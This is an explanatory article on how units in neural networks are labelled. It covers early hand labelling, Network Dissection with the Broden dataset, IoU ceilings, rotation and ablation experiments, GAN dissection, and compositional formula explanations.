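# How neurons and features are labelled, from Network Dissection to explanations written by language models

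## What a unit label is and how units were first named by hand

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of intermediate numbers. Its designers choose the arithmetic that links the layers and training sets the weights, so nobody decides what any intermediate number stands for. Labelling is an attempt to work this out after training. A researcher picks one of the numbers, finds the inputs that make it large, and writes a word, a formula or a sentence that describes them. Labelling is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the early work was largely manual, with researchers examining neurons one at a time and reporting what they saw. From 2017 on, programs did more and more of this work,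 at first by matching neurons to annotated images and later by having language models write the labels.

### Units, activations and probing datasets

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input. The simplest unit is a neuron. Other units include a channel of a convolutional network (a filter that the network applies at every position of an image) and a direction (a weighted sum of neurons). A unit's activation is its value on a given input.

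*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit from a network that classifies photographs of places. The unit is active on table lamps and is labelled "table lamp". Because it is convolutional, it produces a grid of activations for each photograph, one per position. A researcher can therefore see where in the picture the unit is active and how strongly.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. Each unit in these networks has one activation per character. One unit switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. It kept track of quotations about 230 characters long, although the training signal could reach back no more than 100 characters. Another unit started each line at a high value and decayed until the line ended,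 so "position in the line" is a reasonable label for it.

Researchers cannot record a unit's activation on every possible input, so they choose a probing dataset, the collection of inputs on which they record activations to find or check a label. The choice of dataset limits which labels they can tell apart. If every lamp in it stands beside a bed, "lamp" and "bedside table" will fit the lamp unit about equally well, however careful the scoring is.

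### Five choices that every method makes

Labelling methods look very different from one another, but each has to settle the same five things.

1. Which unit to label: a neuron, a channel, a direction, or something that a second network has extracted from the first.
2. Which probing data to record activations on.
3. Which language the labels come from. It may be a fixed list of words, formulas built out of those words, or free sentences. A unit whose theme has no name in the language gets a poor label or none.
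4. Which matching score decides that one label fits the activations better than another.
5. Which test the finished label has to pass, and on whose judgement.

The fifth choice is easy to neglect, because a method that picks the label with the best matching score already produces a number that researchers can report. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing on inputs that were not used to produce the label, because the label may otherwise fit chance patterns in the data. They also divide the test into four parts: the metric, the source of the judgement that a concept is present, the granularity (whole inputs, pixels or tokens) and the probing dataset. Nineteen earlier studies fit this scheme.

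### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

Most matching scores compare two lists with one entry per input. The first list holds the unit's activations. The second records whether the label covers the input, as 1 or 0, or as a value in between where judges disagree. Many scores also need a yes-or-no version of the first list, so the researcher sets a threshold, for instance at the highest 5 per cent of activations, and counts the unit as active above it. Let A be the set of inputs on which the unit is active and C the set that the label covers. Then:

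- recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the unit's active inputs that the label covers;
- precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the inputs covered by the label on which the unit is active;
- intersection over union, or IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets taken together.

Pearson correlation needs no threshold. For each input, we multiply the activation minus its average by the label's value minus its average. The correlation is the mean of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It is 1 when the activations and label values rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

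Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example with four candidate labels to show why the choice of score matters. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the first three, so its true label is "pet".

| Label | Images covered | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
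| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Dog" misses one of the three active images, which costs it recall, but the unit is active on every dog and precision stays perfect. "Animal" covers all the active images and three inactive ones besides; recall is blind to the surplus. A researcher who measured only recall could not choose between "pet" and "animal", and one who measured only precision could not choose between "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the three scores in the table, IoU alone gives "pet" the top mark and gives it to nothing else. On the same six images correlation comes to 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". For "animal" it has no value, because a label that covers every input does not vary. (The example also motivates the sanity tests that Oikarinen and colleagues later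 run on 18 scores.)

The definitions above treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Other authors treat the unit as a detector of the concept and measure how well it detects, which swaps the names of precision and recall but leaves the values unchanged. IoU and correlation are the same either way. Figures below follow the definitions above, whatever the original paper called them.

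### Units with more than one theme

All of this assumes that a unit has one theme, but many units do not. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe polysemanticity as the observation that a single neuron can be active for several disparate classes or concepts, and count it among the core problems of studying neurons individually. A common example, repeated in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?*, is an image neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50, one that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have such neurons too. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,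 Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron among those they examined in a small language model.

If a unit has two equally common themes, such as cats and cars, the label "cat" has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5. The low recall is noticeable only if the sample includes cars. When the strongest activations all come from cats, someone who looks only at those will write "cat", find that it fits every example, and miss the cars.

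### Naming units by eye

Before 2017, researchers connected units with concepts in two ways. The first was to choose a concept and search for a unit that detected it. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network of a billion weights on unlabelled YouTube frames and tested whether any of its neurons could tell faces from other things. They had 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces. For every neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The best neuron sorted the images with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74 per cent. After this search, they looked at the 48 images that activated the neuron most, to confirm that it preferred faces. They ran the same search with cats and human bodies and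 found smaller margins.

This gives a fairly reliable answer about one concept, because the accuracy is measured on images that leave the neuron inactive as well as those that activate it. It provides no information about the rest of the network. A researcher who starts with a neuron and has no concept in mind needs to sort the probing dataset by activation instead and look for what the top-activating examples have in common.

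In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) took about 10 million image regions and displayed the 16 that activated each unit most strongly. They wanted the unit to "speak for itself". Some units responded to a clear subject, such as people or text. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of a polysemantic unit.

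Even when a channel responds to a single theme, a person can misidentify it from the images that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, paired the image patches behind each channel's nine strongest activations with projections of those activations back onto the pixels that caused them. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it. A person who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a theme among the objects.

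### Crowd workers and the top 60 images

The most systematic hand labelling of the period came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with the same architecture. One had been trained to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network had been trained without labels for objects such as lamps and beds, and the researchers wanted to know whether units for them had formed anyway.

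The researchers first cut each image down to the region that drove the unit, so that backgrounds would not distract the workers labelling it. To find that region, they covered a small patch of the image, recorded how far the activation dropped, moved the patch and repeated, about 5,000 times per image. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the 60 segmented images with the highest activation for a unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. As a check, workers could not submit their answers unless they rejected three images on which the unit scored very low.

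A unit's score was the share of its 60 images that fit the theme. The paper calls this precision, but in the terms above it is recall, measured on the top 60 images alone. Around 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent. Colours and simple elements dominated the early layers, and objects dominated the later ones. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 detected no object.

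The strengths of this labelling method were its open vocabulary, its acceptance of several kinds of theme, and its use of workers who had no stake in the result. Its weakness was that, apart from the three check images, the workers saw only the unit's top 60 images and none on which it was inactive. The label "lamp" could therefore score 100 per cent for a unit that is inactive for nearly all lamps. Zhou and colleagues also tested the object units as detectors of lamps, beds and other objects on fully annotated photographs, and reported very good performance for many. But the headline share of interpretable units is based only on the top 60 images.

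Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, later measured what such a score can miss. They ran AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 images that it classified correctly, and used the images' own categories in place of crowd workers. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, far above the 75 per cent threshold. But the dataset held 1,241 images of Monarch butterflies, so the recall was 59/1,241, or 0.05, and IoU was no better. The unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the butterfly images.

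Lowering the threshold does not make the label accurate. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, the unit detected most of them, but more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold showed something else. This is partly because butterflies are so rare in the dataset that even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than correct detections. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that Monarch butterflies have more often than other things do. The label was wrong, or at least much too confident, and nobody could have discovered this from the top 60 images.

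### Do random directions look just as meaningful?

Before the crowd workers started, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already pointed out in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that looking at a neuron's top images assumes that a single neuron is a sensible thing to look at. If φ(x) is the list of all activations in a layer on image x, the activation of neuron i is the inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Inspecting a neuron means finding the held-out images that make this product largest. They ran the same search with a random list v in place of eᵢ, which amounts to inspecting an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons.

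The top images for random mixtures of neurons had as much in common as those for single neurons. On handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random mixture shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single neurons have no special status within it. If so, neuron labels describe an arbitrary set of axes, and labelling another set would have been just as useful.

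The evidence for this was thin, consisting of rows of images and the researchers' own impression that each row had a common theme. They counted nothing and used no outside judges. Digits are also an easy test, since there are only ten of them and the top few images in almost any direction will resemble one another. The result may show that neurons are not special, or only that people can find a theme in any handful of similar pictures. Looking at more top images could not settle which. That required a score that a program could apply in the same way to neurons and to mixtures. Bau and colleagues used such a score in 2017 and found that randomly rotating a layer cut the number of distinct concepts its units matched by 80 per cent.

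## Network Dissection and labels from overlap with segmented images, 2017

The crowd workers who labelled units in 2014 saw little more than each unit's top 60 images. Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a program and a collection of images in which people had already outlined the objects. Their method, Network Dissection, measures how much the unit's active region overlaps each outline and names the unit after the concept with the best overlap. Because the method scores the unit on the whole collection, a lamp unit's score takes into account the lamps that leave it inactive as well as those that activate it. The method works on any convolutional layer and needs no training, only one pass of the images through the network.

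### The Broden dataset

The labels come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. It contains 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the annotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
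| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels, named by a program |

(The categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one.)

Every concept is an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", removed 29 overly general synonyms such as "machine" for a car, and kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in one of the source collections is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

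### From activations to a label

For each unit, the program goes through six steps.

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation at each position.
2. It finds the threshold T that the activation exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Each unit gets its own T, so units with large and small typical activations become comparable.
3. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the annotation. The grid can be coarse: in the last layers of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, it has 14 × 14 positions for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
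4. It marks the pixels where the enlarged grid reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask for image x, written M(x).
5. It compares the mask with the pixels annotated as concept c, written L(x), and adds up the results over images:

   IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

6. It repeats step 5 for every concept and keeps the one with the highest IoU as the label. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept.

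The sums include an image only if it has at least one annotation in the same category as c. The five source collections annotated different things, and a photograph from the texture collection has no object outlines. If the sum for "lamp" included such a photograph, a lamp unit that correctly responded to a lamp in it would get a lower score.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different concepts its detectors match, which they call the number of unique detectors. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer pass the cutoff, and together they match 40 concepts. One unit matches "car" with an IoU of 0.13, and two match "mountain" with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11.

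A unit may pass the cutoff for several concepts, but the method keeps only the best-scoring one. The label for a polysemantic unit therefore omits the other concepts it responds to. Researchers later tried to fix this by building logical formulas from the same masks.

### A ceiling on the score

The threshold in step 2 makes high IoU scores impossible for most concepts, so a score of 0.13 is not as poor as it looks for a detector. If the mask covers a share m of the pixels and the concept covers a share c, their overlap is at most the smaller of m and c, and their union is at least the larger. IoU is therefore at most the smaller share divided by the larger.

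With m = 0.5 per cent and a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, the ceiling is 0.5/5 = 0.10. The unit reaches it when its whole mask lies on the concept, because the mask then covers a tenth of the concept's area. If a concept covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, the ceiling is below 0.04, so no unit can count as a detector of it.

The cutoff is also far stricter for large concepts than for small ones. The last column below gives the fraction of the mask that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

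| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Part of the mask needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

A unit can qualify as a detector of a small object even if 92 per cent of its active area lies outside that object. If sky fills a fifth of the pixels, a unit that responds only to sky can still fail to qualify as a sky detector.

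The calculation assumes that the mask covers 0.5 per cent of the total area of the images in the sum. But Bau and colleagues set that share across all of Broden, before enlarging the grid, while the sum for a concept includes only images annotated for its category. If a unit is active more often in those images than in the rest, its mask covers more of their area and the ceiling rises. If the mask covered 1 per cent, for example, the ceiling for a concept that covers 5 per cent would be 0.20.

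Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tried other thresholds, from the top 0.25 to 4 per cent of activations. They found fewer objects at tighter thresholds and more units labelled as colours, textures and large regions at looser ones, as expected if larger masks fit larger concepts. Two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at 0.5 per cent were both labelled "brown" at looser thresholds.

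Zhou and colleagues prefer the tight setting because it shows what is distinctive about each unit. That is a reasonable aim, but "horse" then describes only the strongest half per cent of the unit's activity, and "brown" may describe the rest better. Scoring against every image in Broden counts the lamps a unit misses, which the crowd workers could not see, but the label still depends on the strongest activations.

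### Checks by human raters

Bau and colleagues tested whether people would accept the labels, using the AlexNet scene network from the 2014 study. For each unit, raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from the 2014 crowd workers, but the raters weren't told which. The test covered only units with a human-written description that an earlier group of raters had approved. The network's convolutional layers run from conv1, nearest the image, to conv5.

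| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an approved human label | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5 the program's labels come within 20 points of the human ones. At conv1 they fall far short, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few words for simple patterns. The breakdown by category in Zhou and colleagues fits this. For scene units at conv5, raters accepted 86 per cent of the program's labels and 81 per cent of the human ones. For texture units, they accepted 39 per cent of the program's labels and 96 per cent of the human ones. People had called one conv4 unit "windows", but the program labelled it "chequered".

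These percentages exclude units for which people had found no acceptable description, so 71 per cent at conv5 means about 138 of the layer's 256 units. The raters also judged only top images, so their votes don't measure how often a unit stays inactive when its concept is present.

### Rotating the layer

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons. An automatic score let Bau and colleagues test this on a whole layer. They took the 256 conv5 activations for an image, f(x), and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q. Each of the 256 new units in Qf(x) is a weighted sum of all the old ones. If concepts were spread equally across all directions, the new units would match about as many concepts as the old ones.

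The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as the axes turned further towards Q.

The rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network and r = Qf(x) are the rotated activations, then g(Qᵀr), which first undoes the rotation, gives the same output as the original network. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, then reinitialised the upper layers and retrained them on the 365 scene classes. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. A layer can therefore be about as useful for classification with far fewer units that match a concept.

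They repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on objects, and the count fell in both. They also found that the older test had misled people because some rotated units, such as the best "head" unit, had top images that looked highly consistent even though their IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original unit's.

However, the result depends on the kind of layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the layer they tested ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative activation with zero. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units there, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, the number stayed level under rotation. The number rose in ConvNeXt,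 a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point.

Their explanation is that ReLU acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors has the same effect before the ReLU as after it, but this is not true of a general rotation. ReLU therefore favours aligning what the network learns with single units, while without it no set of axes is preferred. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units to begin with, so the number could not fall as far. Even so, the 80 per cent drop supports labelling single neurons only in layers with a suitable activation function.

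### Which networks have more detectors

Colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and detectors for objects and parts become common by the fifth. This agrees with what the crowd workers found. The remaining comparisons use the last convolutional layer of each network, where object detectors are most common.

Bau and colleagues compared the number of unique detectors in four network designs. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks had more, and networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs of objects in 1,000 classes. Training on scenes probably produces more detectors because a scene contains many objects, and detecting them helps a network recognise the scene. The ranking partly reflects size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou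 and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

The training task affected both the number and the kind of detectors. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks built from the data itself instead of from human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input.

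Batch normalization, which speeds up training by rescaling activations, left accuracy about the same (50.5 per cent against 50.0) but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely, though they did not test this directly. Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

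Labels can also change when training continues on a new task. Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, and 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. For many of the units that changed, the new concept resembled the old one visually, such as in shape, texture or colour.

### A segmentation model in place of human outlines

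Broden's outlines exist only for Broden's images, so the same group needed another way to outline objects when it turned to image generators. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and trains against a second network that learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. They labelled the generated pictures with a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel to an object, part or material.

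They also replaced the fixed threshold. For each unit and concept, they chose the threshold at which the mask carried the most information about the concept, relative to the total uncertainty in the mask and concept together. The mask can then grow to the size of a large concept, so the ceiling described above no longer applies. The example units still overlapped their concepts only moderately, with scores of 0.34 for "table" in a generator of dining rooms and 0.29 for "sofa" in a generator of living rooms.

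As a check on the program's labels, workers described the top-activating images of all 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half the workers gave the same word. The program had a confident label for 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of them. In one of the five failures, the program labelled a unit "ceiling" after scoring 1,000 images, but the raters judged that label from only the top 20, in which people saw mostly sofas.

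The segmentation model is also limited by its vocabulary. One unit was active on the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The workers recognised the stripes easily, but the model's vocabulary had no term for them, so the unit got no confident label.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used the segmentation model to label units in classifiers, with 1,825 concepts. They returned to a fixed threshold, now the top 1 per cent of activations. This doubles the share of pixels a concept can cover and still reach an IoU of 0.04, to 25 per cent. Because a model draws the outlines instead of people, they contain errors. The segmentation model's average IoU against human annotations was 23.4 per cent for objects and 28.8 per cent for parts, so even a unit that tracked an object perfectly could score badly.

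One unit in a VGG-16 scene classifier matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. It was then tested on ImageNet, which was not used to train the classifier or label the unit. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else. The label therefore holds outside the probing data. But airplanes make up only about 0.2 per cent of ImageNet, and if the threshold is equally accurate on airplanes and other images, only about one in 85 images above it shows an airplane. Gale and colleagues found the same problem with the Monarch butterfly unit.

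### Removing units and forcing them on

Overlap shows that a unit is active where a concept appears, but not whether the network uses the unit. Setting the unit to zero and seeing what changes tests this directly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They were responding to Morcos and colleagues, who had found that units selective for a single class mattered little to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same, but argued that overall accuracy obscures larger losses on particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit reduced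 accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent.

For more than half the units in conv5, removing the unit made at least one class lose over 10 per cent of its accuracy. The largest of 365 drops will look big partly by chance, but removing random directions did less harm to the worst-hit class than removing units. The labels also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. A simple classifier, given a unit's IoU with every concept, picked the right class for 39 per cent of units in networks it had not been trained on.

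In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on training images fell when each one was removed. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on accuracy on held-out images. The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The accuracies below are for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

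| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units barely affected the network's accuracy over all scenes, which fell from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Across the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the network relies mostly on a small group of units to recognise a class. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by their effect and read the labels afterwards. "Snow" and "mountain" suit a ski resort, but a reader can connect many objects to a scene.

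In generators they chose the units by their labels, which is a stricter test. In a generator of church pictures, they set the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

The researchers could also force units on. When they held 20 door units at a high value at a chosen spot on a building, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the building, but almost nothing happened when the spot was on a tree or in the sky. So "door" describes what these units contribute to the picture, but later layers determine whether a door appears.

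In 2018, Bau and colleagues combined the two interventions into one number, the average causal effect. It is the difference between a concept's average area when the units are forced on and when they are forced off, adjusted for how common the concept is. They searched for the 20 units with the largest effect instead of ranking units by IoU. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off such a set removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished, perhaps because the generator had never learned to make a conference room without them.

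The same technique could repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person looking at each unit's top images found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

### What the method cannot name, and a philosopher's objections

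Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit scores badly if its concept is absent from Broden, even if the concept is obvious to a person. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. A unit may also miss the cutoff because it is too specific. For example, one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools overlaps little with "chair". The method scores one unit at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

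Such a unit may therefore score low either because it has no clear theme or because Broden has no label for its theme. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that one family of methods, which matches a network's outputs to annotated concepts, gave very different explanations of the same model when the probing dataset changed.

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that the matches mean much even when the word is available. He argues that a unit that represents a concept should be active when the concept is present, and that removing or changing the unit should remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks Network Dissection gives weak evidence of both. The best example units have an IoU of about 0.3, and the cutoff of 0.04 is unexplained.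 Even in ResNet, which had the most unique detectors, few units pass the cutoff. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit there, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

The complaint about low overlaps is partly unfair, since a mask of 0.5 per cent cannot overlap much with a large object. But the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because the example units in the generators still had overlaps near a third when the threshold was free to adapt, although their coarse grids would also have blurred the edges. The complaint about the cutoff is stronger, because a fixed 0.04 is a very different standard for large and small concepts, and Bau and colleagues give no reason for choosing it.

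Freiesleben points out that removing one unit reduces a class's accuracy by about 8 per cent on average, and infers that a ResNet without all 37 airplane units would still recognise airplanes nearly as well. The ski-resort experiment suggests that groups of units can matter far more than single ones. However, the researchers chose those units for their effect on a class, so the experiment does not settle what would happen to the airplanes. Freiesleben regards the work on generators as a strong step in the right direction, because the researchers changed the units and watched the objects change.

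Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but not the order of the networks. The findings that ResNet has more unique detectors than AlexNet, and that scene training produces more of them than object training, therefore don't depend on the exact cutoff. The stable order doesn't show whether the label on a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 is justified.

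## Logical formulas over concepts, 2020

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score but let the label be a logical formula that combines concepts, so that it could describe units that respond to several things. One of their examples is unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Its best single-concept label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball grounds, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

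The unit is active on bullrings, and no other single concept matched it better than "bullring". But anyone who read that label would wrongly expect the unit to be inactive on a tennis court.

### The formula language

Every concept in the probing dataset is a formula, and if F and G are formulas, so are F AND G, F OR G and NOT F. For images, a concept is a set of pixels. "Water AND blue" covers the pixels annotated with both concepts, "water OR river" covers those annotated with either, and "NOT blue" covers everything outside the blue regions. Each formula therefore has a mask, which a program can compare with the unit's mask as Network Dissection does for single concepts. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts from Broden and kept Network Dissection's threshold, the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

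For text, they added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which takes a word, finds the five words closest to it in a standard set of word vectors, and joins them with OR. For example, NEIGHBORS(couch) covers any sentence that contains one of the five words nearest to "couch".

### Beam search

Three concepts out of 1,105 can form about 12 billion formulas, counting different orders separately. The program cannot test them all, so it uses beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each of them with every other concept (by OR, AND or AND NOT), and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. It tests about 33,000 formulas in each round. Because the program adds one concept at a time, it never builds a formula such as (A OR B) AND (C OR D).

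An invented example with 30 image patches shows the steps. The patches are six vineyards, four orchards, two cornfields, six lawns, two hedges and ten pieces of sky. Everything except the sky is green. The unit is active on ten patches: five vineyards, all four orchards and one cornfield.

| Round | Formula | Patches covered | Active patches among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | 20 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
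| 1 | vineyard | 6 | 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| 1 | orchard | 4 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| 2 | vineyard OR orchard | 10 | 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 2 | green AND NOT lawn | 14 | 10 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| 3 | vineyard OR orchard OR cornfield | 12 | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| 3 | green AND NOT lawn AND NOT hedge | 12 | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The beam has room for all seven concepts after round 1. If the program had kept only the top-scoring concept, "green", it would have missed "vineyard OR orchard" in round 2.

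The tie in round 3 matters more. Both formulas cover the same 12 patches, so no score computed on these patches can separate them, but a reader would take one to mean "crops" and the other to mean "greenery other than lawns and hedges". Telling which is closer to what the unit does would require a new image, such as one of moss.

### Longer formulas and what they cover

Over the 512 units of the ResNet-18 layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Labels also repeated less often. With one concept per unit, 15 units shared the label "pool table", and only 42 per cent of labels belonged to a single unit. With formulas of length three, 97 per cent did. Mu and Andreas read this as evidence that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggested. They may be right, but with billions of formulas to choose from, even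 two units that behave almost identically would rarely get the same one.

The formulas also leave most of the unit's activity unexplained, even among its strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured each label's recall, which is the share of the area above the threshold (the strongest half per cent of activations) that lies inside the label's mask. In the same kind of network, recall averaged 14 per cent for single concepts and 15 per cent for three-concept formulas.

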